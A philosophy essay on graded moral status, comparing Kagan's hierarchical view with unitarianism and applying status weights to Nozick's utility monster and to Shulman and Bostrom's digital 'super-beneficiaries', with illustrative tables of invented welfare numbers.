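# Degrees of Moral Status and the Claims of Super-Beneficiaries

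## Two ways a being could count for more than a human

The utility monster is a thought experiment about a being that gains far more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose by making it. Robert Nozick used it in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare (how well a life goes for whoever lives it). Suppose a human gets one unit of welfare from a kilowatt-hour of electricity and the monster gets a hundred. A utilitarian with a kilowatt-hour to give away must give it to the monster, along with the next one and everything else humans have that the monster could use. Nozick objected that the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which he found unacceptable.

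The word "any" matters because the benefits to Nozick's monster don't shrink as it gets more. Humans usually get less out of each further meal or dollar, which is why utilitarians tend to favour spreading resources around. A being with intense enjoyments but a small appetite would use a few kilowatt-hours and leave the rest for others.

The passage comes from a discussion of animals, in which Nozick examined a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this position, we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may not sacrifice a human for anyone else's benefit. He observed that people may stand to animals as the monster stands to us. If humans always get more utility out of using an animal than the animal loses, the position permits nearly every sacrifice of animals for humans, and Nozick thought this made animals too subordinate. Milburn (2017),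 in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, points out that Nozick rejected the position almost immediately, and that a few pages later he was open to the idea of extraterrestrials who are greater than persons and might therefore warrant different treatment. Nozick thus considered both a being that gets more utility from things than we do and a being with higher moral status than ours.

### Standing, status and efficiency

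A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Standing has no degrees, and a stone has none. Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with standing counts. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan names the two main positions on status.

Unitarianism is the view that all beings with moral standing have the same status, so equal interests count equally no matter whose they are. A mouse's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a human. A unitarian can still rescue a human from a fire before a mouse if the human has more to lose by dying. Unitarians don't have to be utilitarians. Kagan mentions unitarians who believe in rights and would extend the same fundamental rights to animals.

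On the hierarchical view, status comes in degrees, and equal interests of different beings can count unequally. Kagan defends this view, on the ground that the capacities which give a being standing also come in degrees. There are several ways to spell it out. People might have rights that animals lack, or stronger versions of the same rights, or interests that weigh more. (Someone who thinks animals do not count at all is neither a unitarian nor a hierarchy theorist in Kagan's usage, since both camps accept that animals have standing.)

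The idea that interests weigh more or less is the easiest to put into numbers. Call the number by which a hierarchical view multiplies a being's welfare its status weight, and let an ordinary human have a weight of 1. Then, if we only care about totals, the value of giving a being some resource is

welfare the being gains from the resource × the being's status weight.

A being's status-adjusted welfare is its welfare multiplied by the weight of its moral status. A human with a weight of 1 who gets one unit of welfare from a kilowatt-hour of electricity scores 1. A being with the same weight that gets a hundred units scores 100, as does a being that gets one unit but has a weight of 100. These two beings have equally strong claims on the electricity, for unrelated reasons. A unitarian utilitarian would accept the claim based on greater welfare in full but deny that any being could have a weight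 of 100.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish super-beneficiaries, which are "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", from super-patients, which have superhuman moral status. They prefer these terms to "utility monster", which they consider ambiguous, pejorative and possibly offensive to beings that merely have great needs or very good lives. They think the older term comes closest to "super-beneficiary". Nozick's monster fits that description because it gains more than others lose, while its welfare counts in the utilitarian sum at the same rate as everybody else's. Higher moral status would multiply the weight of all its welfare or create special duties towards it, and Nozick's argument relies on neither.

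Shulman and Bostrom focus on super-beneficiaries, partly because super-patients are more controversial. Some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing could exceed. A super-beneficiary could have an enormous claim even if its moral status were only equal to a human's.

### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

The super-beneficiaries Shulman and Bostrom discuss are digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have moral standing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes such minds as still "largely hypothetical". It allows that current AI systems might have moral standing, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some non-obvious way. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and ask what follows.

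"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine paths to superhuman welfare: fast reproduction, a low cost of living, subjective speed, hedonic skew (more time in the pleasant part of the human range), hedonic range (pleasures beyond the human range), preferences that take few resources to satisfy, preferences of superhuman strength, more of the goods that some theories count as valuable in themselves (such as knowledge and friendship), and minds of a more efficient size than ours.

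A digital mind with an ordinary, humanlike inner life would still be a super-beneficiary if it needed very few resources to run. In one illustration, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which adds up to 120 months of life instead of one.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware, because computer clock speeds are millions of times higher than the firing rates of human neurons and signals can travel much faster in hardware than along nerves. At a thousand times human speed, eighty years of experience would take about 29 days. They argue that how much someone gains from living longer depends on experienced time rather than wall-clock time.

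Speeding up a digital mind takes extra hardware, so a subjective year does not get cheaper as the mind gets faster. But a digital mind can keep buying subjective years at a close to constant price until it nears the limits of the technology. A rich human cannot buy a second year of experience to fit inside this one, and soon runs out of purchases that make much difference. Nozick's monster needed this ability to keep benefiting from more resources, which humans lack. The argument from speed applies even if morality is about benefiting those who already exist and we have no duty to create new happy beings, because speeding up an existing mind benefits that mind. People who hold that view can reject the argument from reproduction, at least until the new minds exist.

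The case for hedonic range is more speculative and starts from evolution. If the intensity of pleasures and pains tracks how strongly an animal should respond, natural selection will have tuned it to what was at stake for reproduction. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its future chances to reproduce within moments, and no single meal or sex act matters as much per second. Selection would therefore have favored making our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An engineer might build a mind without this asymmetry, whose best pleasures were as good as the worst pains are bad.

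The evolutionary argument seems a decent reason to think that human pleasure stops short of what is possible. It is a weaker reason to expect anything like a thousandfold gain, because it suggests only that pleasure could be made as intense as pain. Shulman and Bostrom think that bliss entirely outside human experience might be possible, and suggest that a larger and "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense feeling, but these claims go beyond what the evolutionary argument supports.

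Each path has gaps of this kind, and several matter only on particular theories of welfare. Hedonic range matters most if welfare consists of pleasure. Preference strength matters only if welfare consists of getting what one wants, and even then different minds have to be put on a common scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its choices unchanged, so choices alone cannot show that it wants things ten times as much. Shulman and Bostrom rest their case on the number of paths. They argue that whichever popular theory of welfare is right, at least one path probably leads to minds that get vastly more out of resources than humans do, once the technology is mature. That argument depends mostly on the cheap and fast minds, since nearly every theory on which digital minds have welfare will count more life at the same quality as more welfare.

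### Claims on aid and scarce resources

On a simple utilitarian view, Shulman and Bostrom concede, we ought to hand everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Most people believe that individuals have rights, and that nobody may take a person's belongings, let alone her life, just because someone else would benefit more. They can reject the utilitarian conclusion, but super-beneficiaries may still pose a problem for them.

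But the refusal only protects what people already have a right to. Much of what humans live on comes from public budgets or from resources with no settled owner, and most non-utilitarians also think need and benefit should count for something in distributing these. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, paid out of taxes to people whom AI has put out of work. Suppose digital minds reproduce quickly and have at least as good a claim to it as humans do. If everyone gets the same stipend, it falls as the population grows, first below what a human needs to survive and then towards what a digital mind needs. If the state instead aims at equal benefits, it spends most of the money on the minds with the lowest living costs, because the sum that buys a human one more day buys a digital mind a year. Neither policy need violate anyone's rights. To avoid the result, a government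 would have to favour humans over beings of equal status and greater need, or restrict digital reproduction in ways that most people would find intolerable if applied to humans.

Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence*, a draft on AI persons, pairs utility monsters with "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will. Utility monsters are a problem for theories that add up benefits, while fission-fusion monsters are a problem for theories that give each individual a set of rights. For example, a mind that can become a thousand minds before an election and one mind afterwards is hard to fit into a system of one person, one vote.

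Critics of AI rights have recently turned related worries into a political argument. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies may persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would then serve as a pretext for putting human needs second. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. But a being can have moral standing without taking priority over humans. Mice have standing on both of the views Kagan describes, and few people think this threatens human needs. Priority requires a further premise, such as great numbers, great efficiency or high status, and we should ask how likely those are.

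### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people a version of that question in February and March 2025. The group consisted of 18 digital minds researchers, 18 AI research and policy specialists, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who find digital minds plausible or important.

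They asked participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants then estimated what share of all digital-mind welfare, ten years after its creation, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%.

To the sceptics, ten years seemed too short for the breakthroughs such minds would require. They also thought companies would have little commercial motive to build them, since smaller systems are cheaper, easier to manage and more productive. More computing power, they argued, might bring subtler thought without a matching increase in the capacity for joy or suffering. Some participants doubted that "a thousand times a human's welfare" means anything, because it may not make sense to compare or add up feelings across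 such different minds. This last doubt is the most serious, because it would apply at any date. It has less force against minds that live a thousand humanlike years in the time we live one.

On the other side, participants saw no obvious upper limit on welfare in a mind free of biological constraints, citing the speed of computer hardware. Some thought humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Others expected that a group such as utilitarians might build such minds on purpose. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) has since described that motive as a danger in *Suicidal Compassion*. He writes that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

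Participants also noted that the outcome could be close to all or nothing. Arithmetic supports this, since if one digital mind in a thousand had a thousand times the capacity of each of the others, it would hold about half of the total. An answer of 7.5% may reflect a small chance that super-beneficiaries dominate, more than a firm belief that they will exist and matter slightly. That would also help explain why the mean is three times the median.

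The survey question is narrower than Shulman and Bostrom's claim. It covers a single decade, while their claim is about mature technology. It also counts only minds that each have an enormous welfare capacity, which leaves out ordinary minds that are cheap to run. The same participants' median estimates, however, had digital minds matching the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

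Suppose a mind gets a thousand times as much welfare from a kilowatt-hour as a human does. A unitarian has to count all of that welfare. Someone who believes in degrees of status must first decide how much weight the mind's status carries. With a weight of 1, the mind's claim stays a thousand times as strong as the human's. A weight of 2 doubles it, and a weight of one thousandth makes the two claims equal. Grading status could therefore strengthen a super-beneficiary's claim, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and the idea of graded status alone doesn't settle which.

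## How Kagan weights welfare by status, and why

Kagan argues for degrees of status from two premises. The first is that some beings have more of the features that give a being moral standing, or have them in more sophisticated forms. The second is that if a feature makes a being count, having more of it should make the being count for more, unless there is some special explanation for why it doesn't. He concludes that people have a higher status than animals, and that some animals have a higher status than others.

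The second premise is only a presumption, and a unitarian can look for the special explanation that would defeat it. Perhaps the capacity to suffer works as a threshold, as adulthood does for voting. A fifty-year-old has been an adult for longer than a twenty-year-old, but each has one vote. The philosopher Peter Singer, the best-known unitarian, says that "pain is pain", meaning that how bad a pain is depends on its intensity and duration, whoever feels it. If he is right, the sufferer's other abilities don't affect how bad the pain is.

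McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, supports the view that moral status comes in degrees with facts about human development and evolution. Every adult human once had a mind simpler than that of any normal adult mammal, and our ancestors evolved by small steps from animals with simpler minds still. Neither process included a sudden jump from an animal's status to a person's. This is a good argument against a view with one status for animals, a higher one for people and nothing in between. It is weaker against unitarians, who deny that animals and people differ in status.

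### What raises a being's status

In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, a review essay on Kagan's book, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) write that Kagan considers two grounds of status, the capacity for welfare and the capacity for agency, and ends up allowing both. Agency here means having preferences and desires and acting on them. People have a greater capacity for welfare than mice because they can form deeper relationships and acquire more valuable knowledge, and a greater capacity for agency because they can plan and choose in ways that mice cannot.

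Kagan adds two further grounds for status, both concerning capacities a being lacks now. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, gives an example of each. A baby cannot read novels but will probably learn to, and this potential raises its status. Tom, who suffered brain damage in a car accident ten years ago, could have had an unimpaired adult mind today, and this raises his status. Kagan calls the second ground modal personhood, the fact that a being that is not a person could have been one. Both grounds raise the status only of beings that already count because of relevant capacities they have now.

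Modal personhood also comes in degrees. Lloyd (2021) explains in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that a dog might have become a person if people had invented a gene therapy that gives dogs advanced minds. That world is very different from ours, so the dog is a very weak modal person. Tom is a stronger one because his accident could easily not have happened. Kagan can therefore rank severely impaired humans above animals with similar minds without appealing to species as such. But Lloyd thinks that the further status moves from what a being can actually do, the harder it is to see why status should matter so much.

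Kagan holds that agency is enough for moral standing, even in a being that feels nothing. His example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Even if HAL has no experiences, it has aims and acts on them, and Kagan thinks that turning it off forever would wrong it. But he would hesitate to give standing to a being that experienced only the colour blue, if it felt no pleasure or pain and had no preferences about what it saw.

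This verdict on HAL depends on what a desire is. Kagan treats a desire for something as a disposition to act in ways that, given one's beliefs, tend to bring it about. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that a thermostat would then have desires, since it measures the temperature and acts to reach a target, and so would plants, whose moral standing Kagan denies. In correspondence with them, Kagan suggested that real beliefs and desires require more complex representations and responses, which HAL has and a thermostat lacks. They doubt that anyone could draw a principled line between levels of complexity, and suspect that "caring" about something matters only if it feels like something to care.

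Moral standing would not by itself give HAL any welfare. If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, an unfeeling HAL has none, and multiplying by a status weight still gives zero. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, HAL may have plenty. An unfeeling machine with standing might also have rights, which don't have to depend on a sum of welfare.

### Multiplying welfare by status

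Kagan multiplies a being's welfare by a weight for its moral status. McMahan gives the example of an animal whose status is half that of a person. If the person's weight is 1, suffering of −10 makes an outcome worse by 10 when a person experiences it and by 5 when the animal does. The table applies such weights to a human and a mouse. All the numbers are invented.

| What is at stake | Welfare at stake | Status weight | Status-adjusted welfare |
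|---|---|---|---|
| A human's toothache | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| An equally bad toothache in a mouse | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The rest of a human's life | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| The rest of a mouse's life | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A unitarian who adds up welfare would be indifferent between curing a human's toothache and a mouse's equally bad one, while a hierarchy theorist would give the human's ten times the weight. Both would save the human's life before the mouse's, but the unitarian thinks the human's life matters 500 times as much, and the hierarchy theorist 5,000 times as much. Under the hierarchy theorist's formula, we should still treat the mouse if its toothache were more than ten times as bad as the human's.

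The abstract argument establishes the order of the weights but not the quantities that a formula needs. It gives no reason to set a mouse's weight at 0.1 instead of 0.9 or 0.001. Kagan acknowledges this and says that his book offers only a sketch of a hierarchical theory.

Kagan finds it intuitive that welfare matters more when the individual has higher status. If a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, he thinks it is more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd agrees, but for a different reason. Toothache stops people from working, thinking and enjoying their friends, so the human has more welfare at stake even if the pains are equal. To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, and both pains are unexpected, brief and immediately forgotten. In this case, Lloyd doesn't find the human's pain more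 important. This weakens Kagan's evidence but doesn't refute him because, as Lloyd points out, status might make a noticeable difference only when harms are severe.

### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about how welfare should be distributed. Many people believe that more matters than the total amount of welfare. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, sets out four principles that Kagan uses to express this belief, along with Kagan's example of a society in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. Egalitarians object to the gap itself. Prioritarians think that a benefit does more good the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarians want to bring everyone up to a level that is good enough, and desert theorists object because the women deserve no less than the men. All four would favour helping the women,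 even if the men would gain slightly more.

Kagan then puts mice in the place of the women. A mouse has much less welfare than a typical human because its life lacks most of the goods in ours. If it has the same status as we do, each principle should apply to it in the same way, and we should be very troubled by how badly off mice are. To use invented numbers, suppose a good enough life has a welfare level of 60, a person in poverty is at 40, and a contented mouse is at 7. The person falls short by 20 and the mouse by 53, so the mouse has the more urgent claim. Kagan infers that a unitarian would have to shift resources from people to mice, perhaps by leaving out expensive cheeses for them. He finds this absurd, and since he is confident that distribution matters, he rejects unitarianism.

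Kagan prefers to make principles of distribution sensitive to status rather than say they don't apply to animals. He thinks it would be strange if distribution mattered greatly among people but was irrelevant for animals. On the sufficientarian version, beings with simpler minds have a lower baseline. If the mouse's baseline is a tenth of ours, in line with its weight of 0.1, it needs a level of 6, so the contented mouse at 7 has no claim. Another mouse, at 5, falls short by 1, which is a reason to help it, but a much weaker one than on the unitarian view.

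The other principles need a similar adjustment, but the simple formula does not provide it. Multiplying the contented mouse's level of 7 by its weight of 0.1 gives 0.7, which makes the mouse look even worse off and increases its claim to equality. An egalitarian could instead divide 7 by 0.1 to get 70, so that the mouse would be doing as well for a mouse as a person at 70 does for a person. Higher status would then raise both the value of what a being gains and the level at which it counts as well off.

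On desert, Crummett reports that Kagan suggests people might deserve more welfare simply because they are people. This gives Kagan the answer he wants, but a unitarian will see no independent reason to believe it. Kagan acknowledges in the abstract of *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, the chapter of his book that makes these revisions, that the details remain uncertain and that the modified priority view has problems.

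The argument from distribution also does not apply to one kind of unitarian. A utilitarian who cares only about total welfare accepts none of the four principles and so has no reason to compensate mice for being mice. Nozick's utility monster is most a problem for this kind of utilitarian. To answer total utilitarians, Kagan has to rely on the toothache examples and the abstract argument.

### A bednet or a cheese

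Brouwer and van der Deijl argue that unitarians can keep their principles of distribution without giving everything to mice. They imagine spending $10 on either a malaria net for a person or an expensive cheese for a mouse. The mouse is worse off, which strengthens its claim. But people have a much wider range of welfare than mice, so the net may do far more good than the cheese. Suppose the net adds 20 units of welfare and the cheese adds half a unit. A prioritarian who counts gains to the mouse ten times as much values the cheese at 5 units and still buys the net. They would choose the cheese only if the weight exceeded 40.

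Brouwer and van der Deijl add that mice may not be able to suffer as deeply as people, in which case the very worst off would be human. We also don't know how to help mice much. Leaving out cheese could disturb their habitat, and we cannot make them live much longer or ask them what they want. Brouwer and van der Deijl concede that their reply may not work for sufficientarians, who care first about getting everyone up to the baseline.

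This is a good reply about mice, but it depends on mice being hard to benefit. Both considerations would favor helping a being that was badly off and could gain a great deal from few resources.

Crummett accepts the practical point and thinks Kagan has another. Suppose we could give the same benefit to a mouse or to a comfortably off human. Unitarian principles still imply that we should favour the mouse, and that the welfare gap between the species is a serious moral problem whether or not we can do anything about it. Kagan finds these implications impossible to take seriously.

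### Whether to trust the intuition

Kagan's case now rests on how absurd it seems to owe mice anything of the kind. But Kagan also calls our treatment of animals a moral horror and says that almost everyone underestimates what animals think and feel. If so, our sense of what we owe to animals is a poor guide to their status. We could try to correct for this by giving animals more weight than they seem to deserve, but we would have to rely on similar intuitions to decide how much more.

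According to Ouyang, massive redistribution to mice seems absurd to us because of a bias that comes with power. An emperor of ancient China would have found it absurd to give most of his possessions to ordinary people, and we do not take his reaction as evidence about justice. Ouyang expects the bias to be worse in our dealings with animals because our power over them is greater, we more readily treat them as objects, and we find it harder to notice or share their feelings. Animals also cannot protest or revolt until the powerful recognise their claims, as powerless humans can. Ouyang concludes only that the apparent absurdity is weak evidence against massive redistribution to mice, not that we should carry it out.

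Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because people have a similar intuition when they have nothing to lose. Crummett compares mice with Greenland sharks, which may live for three to five hundred years, and supposes that the two have equally developed minds. Mice live for only a year or two, so they are far worse off. Yet if a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' tank or the mice's enclosure, and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would see a strong reason to choose the mice to compensate for their short lives. Kagan's weights can't explain this, because the two animals would have the same status if their minds were equally developed.

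Crummett's explanation is that we care much less about natural inequalities than about those that come from what people do to each other. If we are right to do so, unitarians can say the same about mice and humans, and the supposed absurdity disappears. If we are wrong, our intuitions about natural inequalities are unreliable, including the one Kagan relies on. A sufficientarian could answer that both mice and sharks have good enough lives for animals of their kind, but then Kagan's argument would depend on one contested principle being true, whereas he wanted it to work with any of the four. This objection seems a more serious problem for the argument from distribution than the bednet does, because it applies even to the bare judgement that the gap is not objectionable.

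### Counting the same capacity twice

Brouwer and van der Deijl also object to the weights themselves. A human has more welfare at stake in a rescue than a mouse does because the human has richer psychological capacities. On Kagan's view, the same capacities also raise the human's status, which multiplies the larger stake. In the table above, these capacities account for both the ratio of 500 to 1 and the further factor of ten. Brouwer and van der Deijl think this is unfair to the mouse and unnecessary, since unitarians already favour the human.

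In other cases the capacities seem irrelevant. Suppose a villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it straight away. Brouwer and van der Deijl ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art.

A hierarchy theorist can partly answer the charge of double counting by saying that one capacity matters in two different ways. The ability to plan a life makes more goods available to a person, and it may also give her a will that others should respect. But it would be double counting to say that a being's welfare matters more because the being can have a lot of welfare. So the answer is strongest if status depends mostly on agency and weakest if it depends mostly on capacity for welfare, and Kagan allows status to depend on both.

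The unitarian can also ask why a capacity should affect how much someone's pain matters if it doesn't affect how bad the pain is for them. Respect for a person's will is a good reason not to coerce her, but it is less obviously a reason to treat her toothache first. The double-counting charge therefore casts doubt on multiplying all of a being's welfare by a single number, though it doesn't refute every hierarchical view.

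### Does status change how much suffering matters?

McMahan believes in degrees of status and is torn about this. His clearest case for them concerns killing. A twenty-year-old needs an organ within twelve hours. Surgeons could take it from a young pig that would otherwise live for ten years, or from a dying man who has a few days left and refuses to consent. The pig would lose more good life than the man, and the man's organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, and that the man's higher status best explains why.

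On suffering, McMahan begins with a creature that has no memories, desires or expectations and so lives entirely in the present. Its pain is bad, but there is hardly anyone there apart from the pain. He finds it hard to believe that we have no stronger reason to spare a person the same pain. He suggests that a person's status might multiply the reason by a number above 1. With a multiplier of 2, suffering of −90 in a person would count as −180 and so outweigh suffering of −100 in the creature.

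Kagan's fractions can make an animal's suffering seem to count for less than its full badness for the animal. McMahan's version avoids this, but, as he recognises, it differs mostly in presentation. Kagan could give the simplest creatures a weight of 1 and people a higher weight, and the comparisons between them would stay the same.

McMahan's doubts come from having had kidney stones, which caused pain so extreme that it seemed to fill his whole consciousness. A dog or a chimpanzee could probably have almost the same experience. If a stranger could relieve either him or the animal, but not both, and chose the animal by coin toss, McMahan thinks he could complain that a fellow human should have favoured him, or that the pain kept him from more valuable activities. He doubts that he could, in good faith, complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status.

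Yet McMahan also finds it odd that status should affect the wrongness of killing but not of causing suffering. Death is bad mainly because it deprives someone of a good future, whereas suffering is bad in itself. If status strengthens the reason not to deprive a being of good things, it should also strengthen the reason not to make it suffer. He is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, but finds it hard to believe that it matters much less. On that view, a pig would need at least two weights, a low one for its death and one not far below ours for its pain.

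## Whether status weights rank super-beneficiaries above or below humans

A status weight of 0.1 greatly weakens a mouse's claim when its toothache competes with a human's, but it matters much less for a super-beneficiary. The digital mind in the earlier example gains 1,000 units of welfare from a kilowatt-hour of electricity, while a human gains 1. (These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.) With a weight of 5, the digital mind's claim is 5,000 times as strong as the human's, and with a weight of 0.1 it is still 100 times as strong.

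If the mind's weight is w, its status-adjusted gain is 1,000 × w and the human's is 1, so the human has the stronger claim only if w is below 1/1,000. In general, a being that gets r times as much welfare from a resource as a human does has the weaker claim only if its weight is below 1/r. For Shulman and Bostrom's energy-efficient humanlike minds, which get 120 months of life from the energy that sustains a human for one, that threshold is 1/120. A hierarchy theorist who gives mice a weight of 0.1 could rank the 1,000-unit mind below a human only by counting each unit of the mind's welfare for less than a hundredth of a mouse's.

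This calculation covers a single kilowatt-hour. If the mind gains less from each additional kilowatt-hour, humans will eventually have the stronger claim, and the weight affects how soon. Suppose the mind's gain per kilowatt-hour halves with every 100 it receives, while some human can always gain 1 unit from the next kilowatt-hour.

| Mind's status weight | Strength of its first claim (human's = 1) | Kilowatt-hours it gets before humans have the stronger claim |
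|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | about 1,230 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 660 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

Cutting the mind's status weight from 5 to 0.1 reduces its share by less than half. If its gains from additional resources never shrank, as with Nozick's utility monster, it would get everything at any weight above 1/1,000.

A sceptic could instead dispute the figure of 1,000. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts that some minds can feel more intense pleasures than others. He thinks one of the best ways to compare feelings across minds implies that every mind has the same maximum intensity of feeling. A commenter replied that we could copy a human brain digitally and alter it step by step to make its experiences more intense. They added that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their best pleasure,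 and another's 40 times, so no single scale could equate both extremes across the two people. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple form of his proposal. His doubt also doesn't apply to minds that gain more by living faster or more cheaply.

### How well off is well off enough?

Many people also care about who is worse off. If the digital mind has the same status as we do, this usually favours the human, though how much depends on the principle. On one version of the priority view, the value of an extra unit of welfare is inversely proportional to the recipient's level of welfare. If the human is at 60 and the mind at 100,000, the human's 1 unit has a value of about 0.017 and the mind's 1,000 units a value of about 0.01, so the human has the stronger claim. If the mind were at 50,000, its gain would have a value of about 0.02, and it would have the stronger claim. On this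 version, the human's claim is stronger only if the mind is more than 1,000 times as well off.

A unitarian sufficientarian protects humans better. If the threshold for a good enough life is 60 for everyone, a person in poverty at 40 has a claim and a mind at 250 has none.

Kagan's status-sensitive baselines could reverse this result. If a mouse needs less than a person for a decent life because its mind is simpler, a being with greater capacities than ours should need more. Kagan sets out this scaling for animals, so extending it to such a being is an inference. If the baseline rises in proportion to status, a mind with a weight of 5 has a baseline of 300. At 250, it is better off than almost any human but falls 50 short of its baseline, while the person in poverty falls only 20 short. An egalitarian who divides welfare by status would get 50 for the mind and count it as worse off than a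 human at 60.

But removing a super-beneficiary's shortfall takes little energy. At 1,000 units per kilowatt-hour, the mind needs only 0.05 kilowatt-hours to reach 300, and on a sufficientarian view it then has no further claim. The person needs 20 kilowatt-hours, and a super-patient no more efficient than a human would need 50. Raised baselines therefore threaten humans mainly when there are very many such minds, or when the minds have high status without high efficiency.

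Kagan accepts that there could be superior beings with a higher status than ours. He finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable, and adds in his book that such beings would still have strong duties to us. This is consistent with his ranking people above mice because of their capacities. Those duties are less reassuring when it comes to resources, because they would not weaken the superior beings' claims on us. Superior beings might also fail to fulfil their duties, as Kagan's criticism of our treatment of animals suggests.

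Superior beings might also exaggerate their own status. Crummett imagines an elven philosopher who has read part of Kagan's book. Elves in fantasy stories live for centuries but have roughly human minds, so on Kagan's view they have roughly our status. The elf reasons that if humans and elves had equal status, elves would have to give human interests massive priority, since humans live only about eighty years. The elf finds it obvious that elves have no such obligation, and concludes that humans must have a lower status.

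This argument is Kagan's argument about mice with humans in place of the mice, and its conclusion is false on his own account of status. A digital mind with a humanlike psychology and a thousand years of experience ahead of it could make the same mistake about humans.

Crummett thinks we accept the gap between elves and humans, like the one between mice and sharks, because it is natural. If elves lived longer only because society gave them resources that it denied to humans, we would object. The gap between humans and digital minds would be more like this case, since people would decide how long the minds run and how much they enjoy. So even someone who isn't troubled by how badly off mice are could be troubled by the gap between humans and digital minds.

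Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which companies delete digital minds as soon as a newer version is available, so many mature minds die young although they could have lived very long. If dying young is a great loss or an injustice for someone who could have lived longer, these minds would have an especially strong claim to more time.

### Reasons to rank a digital mind lower

To give the human the stronger claim, a hierarchy theorist needs a reason to assign the super-beneficiary a weight below 1/1,000, and some reasons look like prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles to guard against this. According to the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination is the same, except that the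 beings differ only in how they came into existence. Giving a being a low weight just because it runs on silicon would violate the first principle, and doing so just because a company built it would violate the second.

Neither principle guarantees that digital minds count. Mathers points out that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests, because on this view a digital mind would never have the same experience as a human. This person disputes the 1,000 units rather than the weight. The principles also don't settle the weight of a mind that works very differently from ours. They apply most clearly to a detailed emulation of a human brain. If running the emulation faster doesn't change its status, its weight is 1, but its claim to more time can still be enormous.

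#### Pleasure without agency

A mind that feels intense pleasure but can barely plan or choose is a more promising candidate for a low weight. Schwitzgebel mentions beings with humanlike pleasure but without humanlike rational thought in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). *Artificial Persons* (2026) offers a reason to rank them below us. It holds that the grounds of a status should be as important as the status itself. Personhood brings the protections of citizenship, so it should rest on the capacity to be reasonable and rational, which is more important than faint feeling. On this view, a being that is merely sentient is owed moral consideration, but not the respect owed to persons.

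This is compatible with both non-discrimination principles, since a being with little agency functions differently from a person. But the resulting weight is still far above 1/1,000. If the mind has as little agency as a mouse and so gets the mouse's weight of 0.1, its claim is still 100 times as strong as the human's. On Kagan's view, its weight could be higher than the mouse's, because a capacity for welfare also raises status and this mind's capacity is enormous.

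Someone who based status on agency alone could choose a lower weight, say 1/2,000. But then a mouse with no more agency than the digital mind should have the same weight, and relieving a human's toothache would be 2,000 times as important as relieving an equally bad one in the mouse. Kagan, who thinks that animals count for far more than we acknowledge, could hardly accept that. The weight would also apply to the digital mind's suffering, so an agony of 1,000 units would matter half as much as a human discomfort of 1 unit. Lowering the weight to limit the mind's claim to pleasure therefore also weakens our reason to protect it from torture.

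#### Missing modal personhood

A human with equally little agency would get the same low weight unless something else raised it. Kagan thinks modal personhood raises it, because the human could have been a person. A pleasure machine whose designers never considered giving it an advanced mind might lack modal personhood.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list Kagan's view as a possible exception to the non-discrimination principles. On Kagan's view, two beings with the same functionality and experience can differ in status because one of them came close to being a person. A hierarchy theorist who uses this modal personhood to rank the machine below the human therefore cannot accept the principles without qualification.

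Accepting this drawback achieves little, because a being without modal personhood only lacks a bonus to its weight. If the machine's present capacities give it a weight of 0.1, its weight stays at 0.1. A digital mind that is already a person doesn't need the bonus.

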